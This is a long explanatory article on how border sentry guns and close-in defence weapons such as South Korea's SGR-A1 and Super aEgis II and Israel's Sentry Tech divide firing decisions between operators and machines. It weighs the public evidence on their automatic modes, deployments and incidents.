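# How border sentry guns and close-in defence weapons divide the decision to fire between people and machines

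## How a sentry weapon picks a target and where a person can step in

Sentry guns and close-in weapon systems are fixed weapons that find targets with their own sensors and, in some models and settings, can fire without a person pulling a trigger. A sentry gun watches a border, a fence or the edge of a base for people and vehicles. A close-in weapon system (CIWS) is a short-range automatic gun or missile launcher that serves as a ship or base's last defence against incoming missiles, aircraft or shells. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) surveyed open sources for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* and found only three models of sentry gun, one Israeli and two South Korean. They found automatic air defence systems, which include CIWS, in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. Makers and users of both kinds of weapon usually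 say that a human stays "in the loop", but how much that assurance means depends on where in the firing sequence the human can act.

### The steps of an engagement

A gun on a tower beside a border fence might have a thermal camera, a daylight camera, a loudspeaker and a data link to a control room. If a figure appears two kilometres away at night and walks towards the fence, the encounter can be divided into eight steps: detect, classify, track, select, authorise, fire, assess and stop. Other writers divide the sequence differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), groups detection, identification and tracking under "select" and puts the use of force under "attack".

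The machine is best at detection. Its software picks out a warm, moving shape against a cooler background, and it can do this all night, when a human watcher would get bored. The operator may know things the tower's cameras can't show, such as that a friendly patrol is late or that a farmer has been looking for a lost animal.

The software classifies the shape by comparing it with stored templates and reports a match or no match. These templates, and limits such as speed or course, are the weapon's target criteria. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this method very crude in sentry guns, which can recognise a human but cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. False detections also rise sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background. An operator with a good picture may be able to see whether the figure is a child, wears a uniform, or carries a rifle or a shovel.

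The gun then tracks the figure, keeping its camera and barrel on it as it moves. If the figure drops behind a bank and a figure comes out at the other end, the software may keep tracking as if it were the same one. Norway's military manual, which Sari (2026) cites in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again, and an operator can do so at this point.

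Selection means choosing which figure to engage. When several are in view, software can rank them by preset rules. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that selection is never a single act and never wholly automatic, because people choose a category of target beforehand and the machine then finds a member of it. On this view, a gun left to fire by itself still carries out a human choice, but someone made that choice about a class of targets before the particular figure came into view.

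Whoever holds engagement authority, the right to order or permit fire, authorises it under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom troops may use force. The operator at the fence can call out a warning, wait for the response, send a patrol or do nothing. A machine can play a recorded warning and check for a programmed response. In automatic mode, though, the gun may fire at a figure that meets the criteria without separate permission.

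Computers do most of the aiming whoever gives the command, so a person adds little at the moment of fire. A person matters more in assessing the result when the target is human. The American Phalanx, a ship's gun, checks by itself whether it has destroyed an incoming missile. But a person who falls down may be dead, wounded or taking cover, and the law of war forbids a further attack on someone whose wounds have left them defenceless, so somebody has to look. A person can also break off the attack at any earlier step, provided that someone is watching and the link works. A speaker at the ICRC meeting said that the commander of C-RAM, a land-based gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, decides when to switch it on, oversees it and can switch it off at any time.

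### In, on and out of the loop

The usual labels for the person's role come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire at a target until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself once switched on, while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) pairs "on the loop" with the Pentagon's term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". These systems are a subclass of the weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

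If the operator hesitates or the screen goes blank, a weapon with an operator in the loop does not fire, but one with an operator on the loop can still fire.

A single gun can fit all three descriptions, and South Korea's Super aEgis II is the clearest example. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its maker, DODAAM, first designed it to carry out every step by itself, then added safeguards after prospective buyers worried about mistakes. The revised gun has three modes. In the first, an operator enters a password to unlock the firing function and then gives the command to shoot. In the second, the gun acts alone while an operator supervises and can override it. In the third, it runs without live supervision. Because the barrel and cameras are the same in every mode, "human in the loop" describes a setting, and applying the term to a model of gun is incomplete without naming the mode.

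Even when the mode is known, its label can overstate how much control a person has. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. It also quoted a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured such weapons but thought oversight worthless if the operator was "merely a rubber stamp". Approval by a human in the loop can also mean little because, as Sari notes, automation can reduce the operator's role to confirming what the system proposes. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the phrase is appealing but calls it a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes.

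### Four questions to ask of each weapon

Four questions get closer to the facts than the labels do.

1. What can the machine do alone?
2. Who sets it, and to what mode and target criteria?
3. What can the operator check before the shot?
4. Is there time to refuse?

The third and fourth concern whether an operator's consent means anything. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the US National Defense University, set a similar standard for military AI in general. They define involvement as being able to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output, either at the point of decision or earlier, through authority over its design. They consider passive monitoring insufficient. An operator who sees only a box marked "human" on a screen can approve or refuse, but has no information with which to challenge the label. Automation bias, the tendency to accept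 a machine's output without checking it, makes approval more likely.

A person has far more time to step in with a border sentry gun than with a close-in defence weapon. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour takes about 24 minutes to cover two kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in less than seven seconds. Participants at the ICRC meeting asked whether defences against missiles and rockets realistically leave time for anyone to intervene. A speaker replied that C-RAM operated only for limited periods, which affects how often the problem arises but does not answer their question.

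People often confuse what a weapon's hardware and software allow (technical capability), the mode and limits an army has ordered (official configuration), and what a given crew does on a given night (actual practice). At the same meeting, for example, a participant asked whether Israel's Sentry Tech gun could also fire autonomously, and the speaker answered that it was "only used to fire by remote control". That answer described the gun's use rather than its capability, and would be true whether the gun had no automatic mode or had one that nobody had switched on.

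The distinction matters because a gun's capabilities can easily change. The background paper for the meeting described existing sentry guns as apparently selecting targets by themselves but needing a person's remote authorisation to attack. It added that a software change could let them attack without it. A gun's ability to fire by itself does not prove that any army has let it do so, though the two are often confused.

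### Which evidence can settle what

Accident investigations are the best public evidence of how crews use these weapons in practice. Investigators can usually question the crew and read recorded data, so they can establish which mode a weapon was in, what its displays showed and what people did next. After the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, for example, investigators could compare the combat system's data with what the crew believed. But an investigation covers a single accident, so it is risky to infer from it how crews behave on ordinary days.

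Manuals and doctrine can show that a mode exists, who may select it and what the crew should do in it, but not whether crews follow them. Armed forces also keep many of them secret. Boulanin and Verbruggen found too little information on the rules of engagement for air defence systems to compare them in detail, and could only assume that close-in weapon systems normally run with a human on the loop. For another 31 systems that help operators to recognise targets, they could not tell from open sources whether the weapon could also attack by itself.

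First-hand reporting can establish what a journalist saw a gun do and what its makers or users said about it. But the maker sets the conditions of a demonstration, and many later publications may rely on a single article. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite Simon Parkin's BBC report *Killer Robots: The Soldiers That Never Sleep* (2015) for the three modes of the Super aEgis II. The ICRC's background paper cites the same report, together with an older article from *Wired*, for the suggestion that sentry guns can attack autonomously. The BBC report and the two publications that cite it are therefore not three independent sources.

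Official statements show what a government is willing to commit to in public, which is useful if its practice later differs. They are weak evidence of the practice itself, and their wording needs the same care as the answer about Sentry Tech. Makers' brochures come last, though they are decent evidence that a company offers a feature and may be better evidence of bare capability than a minister's assurance. They don't show how a weapon performs in rain or fog, or what customers do with it after delivery. DODAAM has said that all users of the Super aEgis II at the time had set it to require human approval. This may well be true, but it is a seller's account of its customers' settings, which the customers could have changed since.

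### Why a person is a harder target to classify than a missile

Phalanx's control system assesses incoming missiles by their motion. It tests whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship and whether its speed falls between set limits. Something fast and on course to hit the ship is a threat almost whatever it is. A missile's legal status is also fairly stable. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classes enemy weapons as military objectives by nature, which are less likely than other objects to have become protected between the moment a crew switches a system on and the moment it fires.

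Mistakes still happen, mostly with aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that friendly aircraft answer. It can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't answer isn't necessarily an enemy. Boulanin and Verbruggen also report that IFF is uncommon on close-in weapon systems. A speaker at the 2016 meeting said that Israel's Iron Dome, a missile defence system, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats.

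Heat and movement sensors can give good evidence that the figure at the fence is human, but not that there are grounds to shoot. In an armed conflict, those grounds depend on the person's status, conduct and intent. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to help the enemy, he is taking part in the fighting and soldiers may attack him while he does so, but he remains protected if he means to sell the weapons for his own gain. A camera would record the same theft in either case. Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, a policy note for the British group Article 36, points to the rule that attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not protected. Matching a human outline does very little to verify this. Along a peacetime border, police and human rights rules may apply instead, which the ICRC's paper leaves aside.

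Whether a person is a lawful target can change within seconds. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. South Korea's SGR-A1, since retired, could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. That would cover only one gesture, which some people can't make. The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed sign of surrender, that states disagree even about the meaning of a white flag, and that wounded people may lie still or gesture incoherently.

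In favour of autonomy, one speaker in 2016 noted that a machine could wait longer than a soldier for signs of hostility before targeting anyone, but waiting helps only if the software can recognise those signs. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that some lawyers think an unsupervised sentry gun could be lawful where nobody expects civilians and the circumstances make force proportionate, such as the zone between the two Koreas. This approach assumes that everyone who enters the area is a target, including a defector or someone who is lost. Parkin also saw the difficulty as arising where friend and foe could mix.

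The main argument for letting a ship's gun fire by itself is that no sailor could react in time. That argument is much weaker for a border sentry gun when a person approaching on foot may still be twenty minutes away. It becomes somewhat stronger once the person is within rifle range and raises something to the shoulder, but that is also when the software is least able to tell what the object is.

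## South Korea's sentry guns: SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II

South Korean companies developed two of the three known models of sentry gun, both for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip of land about four kilometres wide and 250 kilometres long that has separated the two Koreas since the armistice of 1953. The Military Demarcation Line runs along its middle. South Korean soldiers watch the North from guard posts (GPs), which are small fortified positions inside the zone, and from general outposts (GOPs), which stand along the fence at its southern edge. Samsung Techwin, the Samsung group's defence and camera company, finished developing the SGR-A1 in 2006. DODAAM, a smaller firm, finished the Super aEgis II in 2010.

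### Where the SGR-A1 stood

The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) reported that the SGR-A1 was due on the border before the end of that year. The schedule seems to have slipped. *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), from the military-affairs website StrategyPage, reported that the sensors in an earlier project with armed robots had failed to detect refugees and North Korean soldiers trying to cross, and that the army was now looking at foreign equipment, probably including Israeli models. Samsung was a contractor on the project, so the equipment that performed poorly may have included an early SGR-A1. StrategyPage's account is a summary rather than a test report, but it would explain why the army was still running trials three years later.

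A defence ministry spokesman confirmed the trial in Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010), saying that "our military has been testing such robots along the border". He described two robots combined into one unit, with equipment for surveillance, tracking, firing and voice recognition, but declined to give details. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, reported that the army had installed the unit in June at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ, at a cost of 400 million won, then about $330,000.

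Other outlets mostly repeated Yonhap. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) cites the agency in reporting that the robot was at a guard post "on the southern side" of the zone and had a machine gun and a 40-millimetre automatic grenade launcher. If the trial succeeded, the army would put robots at guard posts along the whole DMZ. Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* gives the same price, month and location, so it probably draws on the same report. The US military newspaper Stars and Stripes also spoke to officials, who said the experiment would last until the end of the year but would not disclose the number of robots or their locations. It described the robots as "operated remotely just outside the southern boundary" of the zone, which could refer to the location of the guns or only to that of their operators.

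Boulanin and Verbruggen, in their 2017 survey for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, write instead that South Korea has never fielded either gun in the demilitarized zone because the armistice prohibits weapons there. They add that the army tried out the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq and has since retired it.

The difference between "in" and "along" the zone explains part of this disagreement. A gun on the southern fence is along the border but not in the DMZ, which fits both the ministry spokesman's words and the survey. "On the southern side" could mean the southern half of the zone or the ground just beyond it. Yonhap's "guard post" is harder to reconcile with a gun on the fence, because the South Korean military uses that term for positions inside the zone and calls those on the fence general outposts. A journalist or translator could easily have confused the two terms.

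The word "fielded" may explain more, because an army that tries out one unit for six months has not adopted it. SIPRI itself describes the use in Iraq and Afghanistan as experimental. Its statement could therefore be true even if an SGR-A1 was stationed at a guard post inside the zone for the second half of 2010.

However, the survey's reason for its statement is wrong, or at least too simple. Paragraph 10 of the Armistice Agreement forbids most people in the zone to carry arms unless the Military Armistice Commission, which oversees the truce, authorises it. The agreement therefore does not ban arms outright, and South Korea has kept guns in the zone for years. When the two Koreas agreed in 2018 to remove their guard posts, the first phase was the "withdrawal of all firearms and equipment", according to the Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020). In April 2025 a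 soldier at a guard post inside the zone accidentally fired a heavy machine gun towards the North, according to The Korea Times' *South Korean soldier accidentally fires machine gun at inter-Korean border* (2025).

On 3 May 2020, North Korean troops hit another guard post with four rounds, and the South Koreans fired back. The United Nations Command (2020), which enforces the armistice on the southern side, investigated and found that both armies had violated the armistice by firing. Its published findings contain no objection to the South Korean guns at the post, and it refers to the post as its own, "UNC guard post 250". The armistice therefore does not prove that the SGR-A1 stayed out of the zone. Most likely, one trial unit stood at a post in the central section, either inside the zone or at its edge, and the army never deployed the gun more widely.

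Neither the army nor Samsung appears to have published the results of the trial, in Korean or in English. In 2015 Alexander Velez-Green, then a research intern at a Washington think tank, mentioned reports that several units were operational. By 2017 the Stockholm survey listed the gun as retired, without a date or a reason. Indirect evidence suggests that the trial did not lead to general use. The Ministry of National Defense's white paper said that the army covered the gaps left by withdrawn guard posts with surveillance cameras and thermal observation devices along the fences. It did not list sentry guns, though it might have left them out because the list was of surveillance equipment. But in May 2020, ten years after the army had talked of putting robots along the whole line, the gun that troops tried to fire by remote control was a standard K-6 machine gun.

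### Whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself

Published accounts agree on most of what was supposed to happen when somebody walked into the SGR-A1's view. The sensors would detect the person, a voice would challenge them, the system would alert a command centre, and an operator there would either order it to fire or do nothing. In 2010, Agence France-Presse described the detection, the alert and the operator's order.

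Velez-Green (2015) reports in *The South Korean Sentry*, an essay for the website Lawfare, that the gun had three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software. It could spot a target two miles away by day and one mile away at night, and its light machine gun had a range of 800 metres. Someone spotted a mile away on a clear night would need almost ten minutes to walk into range. Hills and trees would often shorten that time, but on open ground an operator would have time to look, call out and ask a superior.

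Accounts differ over who speaks to the intruder. In Velez-Green's, the robot issues the warning and checks whether the intruder drops any weapon and raises both hands. In SIPRI's, the operator takes over as soon as the alarm sounds, speaks to the intruder through the gun's audio equipment and decides what to do based on the reaction. An operator who has just spoken to a frightened farmer knows much more than one who sees only that the software has detected no surrender. SIPRI's survey, citing Stars and Stripes, also says that each robot needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. If so, the operator may not have had the authority to decide whether to fire.

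Sources disagree about whether the gun needed an operator's order to fire. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic mode in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research. Velez-Green cites their report as confirmation, along with the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the *International Review of the Red Cross* and several news outlets including the BBC and NBC, and concludes that "reliable reports" show the gun could work with a human on the loop. But he gives no sign that any of these sources had tested the gun or examined its software. Several may have relied on the same early articles, in which case citing them all adds little evidence.

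Only one piece of evidence on that side comes from someone who built the gun. Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's development team, said in 2007 that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green argues that this implies the robot could make the decision. That is a reasonable guess, because people seldom say that a machine should not do something it cannot do. But an engineer might also say this to explain why the team had left out automatic fire. Yoo made the remark in an interview with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose magazine published *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007). Its abstract describes a robot that can tell people from animals and "if necessary, can fire its built-in machine gun", which leaves open whether a person or the robot decides that firing is necessary.

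Samsung has said otherwise. In 2007 the company told *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots could carry out surveillance automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Huh's claim was about what the gun can do, which goes further than a promise about how the army would use it. Both statements are first-hand, but they come from the manufacturer of a controversial product.

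Velez-Green discounts the denial on the grounds that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode. He quotes Peter Asaro, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, who said the South Koreans had "got a lot of bad press" over killer robots on their border. But a motive to deny an automatic mode is poor evidence that one existed. Samsung was also describing the key in 2007, three years before the trial made headlines, although The Register was already joking about "killer robots" that March.

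The survey's claim that the SGR-A1 could only alert an operator is no better supported. The same passage also covers Israel's remotely operated Sentry Tech, and its footnote cites a *Jane's Defence Weekly* article about the deployment of Sentry Tech on the Gaza border. The article may support only what the survey says about the Israeli system.

These statements could all be true if an early version had an automatic mode and Samsung removed or disabled it before the trial. The public evidence supports saying that the army tested the SGR-A1 with a human in the loop, but nobody has published a manual, test record or description of the firing circuit that would show whether the gun could also have fired without one.

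Velez-Green favours an automatic mode for guns on this border. Attackers who came in waves, or at several points at once, could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. A gun that could fire without approval would make an attack more likely to fail, so North Korea would be less likely to try one. He accepts that the sensors cannot distinguish combatants from civilians, but argues that this matters less in the DMZ because no civilians live among its fortifications and most refugees leave North Korea through China. He writes that Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human in the zone as an enemy.

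That target criterion is very broad and would often be wrong. South Korean soldiers work in the zone, and a North Korean mine injured three of their service members near the demarcation line in September 2026. North Korean soldiers also sometimes cross the line and go back. DW reported on one such crossing in August 2025. South Korean troops fired warning shots, which Seoul called standard procedure, and the North Koreans returned to their side. A gun that treated everyone as an enemy might have killed them. Velez-Green concedes that a supervisor would probably be able to stop the gun only after it had shot the first wrong person.

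His argument is stronger for an invasion than for ordinary days at the border, when a single mistaken killing could start the fighting that the gun is there to deter. An army could keep the automatic mode off until an invasion began, but it would still have to decide who could switch it on and on what evidence.

### The password on the Super aEgis II

The Super aEgis II's ability to fire by itself is not disputed, because DODAAM has acknowledged designing it to do so. The turret takes a 12.7-millimetre machine gun and turns through a full circle at 60 degrees a second. The company says it can detect a human-sized target at three kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. SIPRI sensibly qualifies these manufacturer's figures with the word "supposedly".

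Detection range is the distance at which the sensors register something the size of a person. An operator would need a much closer or sharper view to see what that person was carrying. Detection at long range gives operators time to respond to someone on foot, but a car at 60 kilometres an hour would cover the night-time range in just over two minutes. That is enough time to call out a warning and telephone a gatehouse, but perhaps not to find out why the driver hasn't stopped.

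DODAAM gave the gun a speech interface so that it could question and warn people by itself. SIPRI, citing Parkin's BBC report, says the gun can also sense explosives under a person's outer clothing and that the company was working on software to tell friend from foe by features of the uniform. Uniforms would indicate a person's status slightly better than heat and movement do, but recognising them would not help with a defector who arrived in enemy uniform or an attacker in civilian clothes.

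South Korea paid for the development of both guns with the DMZ in mind, but the Super aEgis II's known users are in the Gulf. They reportedly include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use it to guard air bases and other important sites. Velez-Green's argument for treating everyone in the DMZ as hostile would not apply to an air base, where mechanics, delivery drivers and visiting relatives come and go every day. Velez-Green limits the argument to borders where an army can keep civilians out.

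DODAAM added the password and the choice of modes because buyers were worried, and the company says all of them chose the mode that requires human approval.

The request is good evidence of what customers wanted. Armed forces and guards with valuable sites to protect had been offered a gun that could do everything by itself, and they were willing to accept a slower one. They evidently did not think that an operator's delay would defeat the gun's purpose at those sites. This counts against the view that a sentry gun needs automatic fire to be useful, though the same customers might choose differently in a war.

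The password controls who can fire the gun. It should stop an untrained guard or an intruder in the control room from using the weapon, and it makes an accidental shot less likely. It protects the person in front of the gun less than it may seem to, because it gives the operator no further information about the target. Its value also depends on how often operators must enter it. If they have to enter it for every encounter, it forces a pause, but if someone enters it once, at the start of a shift, the only step left in later encounters is the command to shoot. Public accounts do not describe which routine customers follow.

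The safeguard is a setting, and the gun still has two modes in which it fires without approval. A customer with the authority to change modes can therefore undo the safeguard without buying new equipment. There is no public information on how the mode switch is protected, including whether it needs a different password, whether a local commander can change it, or whether the gun records the change. A physical break in the firing circuit that only a person could close would be stronger evidence of control, because an inspector could look for it. The key that Samsung described for the SGR-A1 may have worked this way.

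### Who may fire on the border in 2026

South Korea has connected ordinary machine guns on its own border to remote controls. The clash of May 2020 provides the best public record of how such a gun works in a real incident. The K-6 machine gun at the guard post was part of a remote weapon station, a mounted gun that an operator aims and fires from elsewhere through a camera and a control link. Yang Nak-gyu, a defence reporter for the Asia Business Daily, writes that the station is meant to let soldiers shoot from the command room without exposing themselves to enemy fire.

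The North Korean rounds struck the post's outer wall at 7.41 in the morning. By 7.45 everyone was at combat readiness, and at 7.51 the deputy commander found three bullet marks. At 7.56 the battalion commander, who was on his way to work, ordered the post to return fire. From 8.01 to 8.04 the crew tried to fire the K-6 by remote control, but its firing pin had broken and three attempts to get it working failed. At 8.13 the regimental commander, who was following events by video link, ordered the crew to use a lighter K-3 machine gun, and they fired 15 rounds. Five minutes later the division commander ordered them to fire the K-6 by hand, and they fired 15 more.

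This account contains no sign that the gun could choose a target. The third and fourth of the four questions have unusually clear answers here. The crew could check a good deal before they fired. They had felt the impacts and found the marks, and the post's commander had worked out which North Korean position the shots came from. The crew also had time to refuse, because 32 minutes passed between the first impact and the first return shot.

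Even so, the United Nations Command found that the return fire had broken the armistice, and it could not determine whether the North Koreans had fired on purpose. People had controlled every South Korean shot and had half an hour to think. Requiring a person's approval ensures that somebody makes the decision to fire, but it doesn't ensure that the decision is a good one.

In this incident, the decision to fire came from three officers at three levels of command, one of them watching on a screen. The soldiers at the controls carried out orders from people who were not there. Critics complained that the post had waited for permission, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff responded by explaining the rule. As Yang reports it, the battalion commander normally orders the firing of heavy weapons such as the K-6, but the commander of the guard post may act first when necessary. This appears to be the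 clearest public statement of who can authorise fire from a remote-controlled gun on this border, although the Joint Chiefs did not spell out the limits of the exception.

Events in 2026 gave reason to doubt that written rules describe what front-line units do. In July the army's Ground Operations Command began inspecting all its corps, after the 1st Corps had changed its instructions so that guards served without live rounds loaded (Edaily, *軍, '최전방 GP 빈 총 근무' 논란에 전 군단 경계 작전 실태 점검*, 2026). By October the defence ministry had found many more unloaded weapons in the 2nd and 3rd Corps, including both crew-served and individual weapons, at guard posts and general outposts (Seoul Shinmun, *1군단 이어 2·3군단 ‘빈총 경계’… 국방부, 지작사·예하 군단 경고*, 2026). Some units had changed the practice without official written authorisation, and had done too little to report or correct it.

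Several corps had made their guns harder to fire by keeping them in a state that their superiors had not approved. The accidental shot of April 2025 shows why a commander might prefer an empty chamber. An officer could have checked any one of the guns by opening it, but it took a special inspection to establish how widespread the practice was. The official setting therefore may not show how a weapon is actually kept. A mode in a sentry gun's software would be harder to see from outside, though it would be easier to audit if the system kept a log and someone at headquarters read it.

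Brigades from the front-line divisions currently take turns guarding the general outposts on the border, but the army plans to replace this rotation with permanent units, according to *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026). On 1 October 2027 it intends to set up permanent security groups in the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions. If these do well, it will form security brigades at corps level, which will free the combat units behind them to train. The army is short of soldiers and wants AI-based surveillance to take over much of the watching.

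Permanent crews might know their equipment better than rotating brigades, including how often it raises false alarms. They might also get used to accepting its alerts, especially if fewer people have to watch more screens. Automation bias could then matter even though the gun had no automatic mode, because the software would select which figures the operator looked at.

Other plans extend automation into the DMZ itself. In March 2026 a government official said the army would begin full-scale rebuilding of one of the 11 guard posts it had demolished under the 2018 agreement, with a design combining soldiers and unmanned surveillance (Asia Economy, *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*). After the mine explosion that September, the army chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, told the commander of US forces in Korea that robots and drones should go into the DMZ in place of soldiers. *Army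 chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the American commander agreed and that both wanted thorough testing first. The public discussion after the explosion was about robot dogs that could search and scout dangerous ground.

Kim's main worry was that a machine might stray across the demarcation line and set off an incident. He also acknowledged that the armistice restricts what the army can do in the zone, and the United Nations Command is helping to study how the machines could operate there safely. His account is closer to how the armistice limits weapons in practice than the SIPRI survey's description of a flat ban. South Korea can bring equipment into the zone, but it has to work out the terms with the Command, which enforces the truce.

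In October 2026 the army told parliament that it would turn all its units into "AI smart units" by 2034, and its plans include processing targets, according to the news agency Newspim in *육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 'AI 스마트부대' 전환* (2026). South Korea already has remote-controlled machine guns on the border and is adding software that detects people. If the army connected them, it would have most of what made up an SGR-A1. The battalion commander's order could then become either a step that the system requires or a rule that the crew is left to follow. The defence ministry said that October that it wanted a defence AI law in place by the end of the year, as Lee Jong-yoon of Financial News reported in *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정* (2026). Such a law would be an obvious place to specify whether the order must be built into the system or left to the crew.

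## Israel's remote-controlled guns on the Gaza fence

In 2008, Israel's army connected remote-controlled machine guns on the fence around Gaza to a network of border sensors. Rafael, a state-owned arms company, developed the system and sells it as Sentry Tech. The army calls it Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees-shoots", and English-language reports also call it See-Shoot or Spot and Shoot. Of the three sentry guns in SIPRI's survey, it appears to be the only one with a public record of killing people.

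### The towers and the control room

Each station has a machine gun and a camera on a tower or concrete pillbox, under an armoured cover that operators open remotely. The gun mount comes from a remote weapon station that Rafael built for armoured vehicles, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza*. The operator sits a metre or two below the gun in the vehicle version, but can sit kilometres away from the guns on the fence because a fibre-optic cable connects them.

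The number of guns is unclear. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) gives a range of 2,000 metres for towers with a 12.7-millimetre gun and 800 metres for those with a 7.62-millimetre gun, and estimates that 16 or 17 towers could cover the whole border. The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* (2010) reports a tower every few hundred metres, which would mean more than a hundred on a 60-kilometre border. Neither figure is a count, since the first estimates how many towers the army would need and the second is calculated from the reported spacing.

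In March 2008, Ynet's *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza* reported that the army had started with a single system north of the Strip and would soon declare it operational. According to The National, soldiers at first used the system only for surveillance and later began firing with it.

In 2016, the reporter Emily Harris visited a windowless control room at Nahal Oz, a base beside the border, for NPR's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video*. Women soldiers there watched the Strip around the clock. Each had three screens with five views on each screen, and could zoom in or switch between colour, black-and-white and thermal images. They also controlled a camera and a machine gun at a post a couple of miles away.

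These soldiers are known as lookouts, and they mostly watch and report; firing the gun is a small part of their work. The fullest first-hand record is *Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front* (Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah, 2024), an oral history by a retired judge and two professors who interviewed lookouts, their commanders and bereaved parents after the attack of 7 October 2023. Some people had blamed the interviewees for the disaster, so they had reasons to defend their conduct. But they spoke anonymously, and they were more willing than an army spokesman to describe equipment that didn't work.

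### From an alert to a shot

If someone walks towards the fence at night, either the software alerts the lookout or she sees the person herself. In fog she can turn on a radar. When Harris visited, the lookout marked a person's position with a red diamond on the screen, which set off a siren in the room and sent the data up the chain of command or to soldiers in the field.

A lookout from Nahal Oz told Rotlevy and colleagues that when the system was faulty, it might alert her to someone only when they were 50 metres from the fence, instead of 150 or 200. For a person walking at five kilometres an hour, that cuts the warning from about two minutes to just over half a minute. She said that commanders would first accuse the lookout of missing the person, and an inquiry would later find that the software had failed. This resembles automation bias, except that the operator's superiors, rather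 than the operator, trusted the machine too much.

The network then passes the man's position to the gun's own camera, which turns towards him so that the operator can find and follow him. *Wouldn't you just love for them to be your neighbor?* (Shachtman, 2009), a repost of his 2007 *Wired* article, quotes a description of this step from *Jane's Defence Weekly*. The operator opens the armoured cover and brings out the gun. According to *The National*, she decides whether the man is suspicious, an officer gives or refuses permission to fire, and she fires with a joystick. Microphones on the tower let her hear the shot.

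Every account describes a person pressing the button, but only some mention an officer giving permission. Ynet's 2008 report says soldiers in the operations room identify attackers and fire "at the push of a button". Neither it nor StrategyPage's description of the operators' part mentions an officer's permission. Both reports are short, so the omission doesn't show that operators could fire on their own authority. The evidence for the officer's role comes from The National and a 2007 account of how the army planned to start using the system, neither of which gives the officer's rank.

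It also matters whether the officer can see the man. Several officers told Rotlevy and colleagues that the control rooms belong beside the combat battalions because a commander can walk in, look at the screen and ask the lookout what she has noticed. An officer who does this before permitting a shot can check what the lookout sees, while one who only hears a description over the radio adds authority to the decision but very little information. Public accounts do not specify whether the army requires the officer to look at the screen or allows a radio description to suffice.

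An officer told Ynet in 2008 that soldiers would "be able to distinguish between terrorists and innocent civilians" with the system. No public account describes software that makes this distinction, so it depends on the operator, who may be fairly good at it. Lookouts watch the same stretch of land for months and learn who farms it. One officer told Rotlevy and colleagues that a soldier living beside her sector would be sharper than one who spent four hours at a screen in the army's Tel Aviv headquarters.

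Soldiers now have fewer ways to find out more about a man approaching the fence. Before the guns arrived, Egozi reported in *Army to deploy surveillance system near Gaza* that they would fire instantly, while a patrol needed several minutes to drive to the spot. The army saw the delay as a weakness, but it gave the man time to turn back, and soldiers who arrived could shout to him or arrest him.

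By late 2014 the army no longer routinely sent soldiers to patrol the southern part of the fence, because regular patrols are easy to ambush. Captain Avidav Goldstein, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Remote patrol*, said that cameras, sensors, remote-controlled guns and unmanned cars took the patrols' place. The cars had nine cameras and a megaphone, so the army could still look more closely and call out a warning there.

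### The "closed loop" of 2007

*Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (Opall-Rome, 2007), an article in the American trade weekly Defense News, described a procedure in which operators pushed a button to fire after somebody had verified the target and authorised its destruction. But Opall-Rome also wrote that the army was creating "automated kill zones" around Gaza, a phrase that suggests a gun that shoots whatever enters. The belief that Israel planned to let these guns fire by themselves goes back largely to this article.

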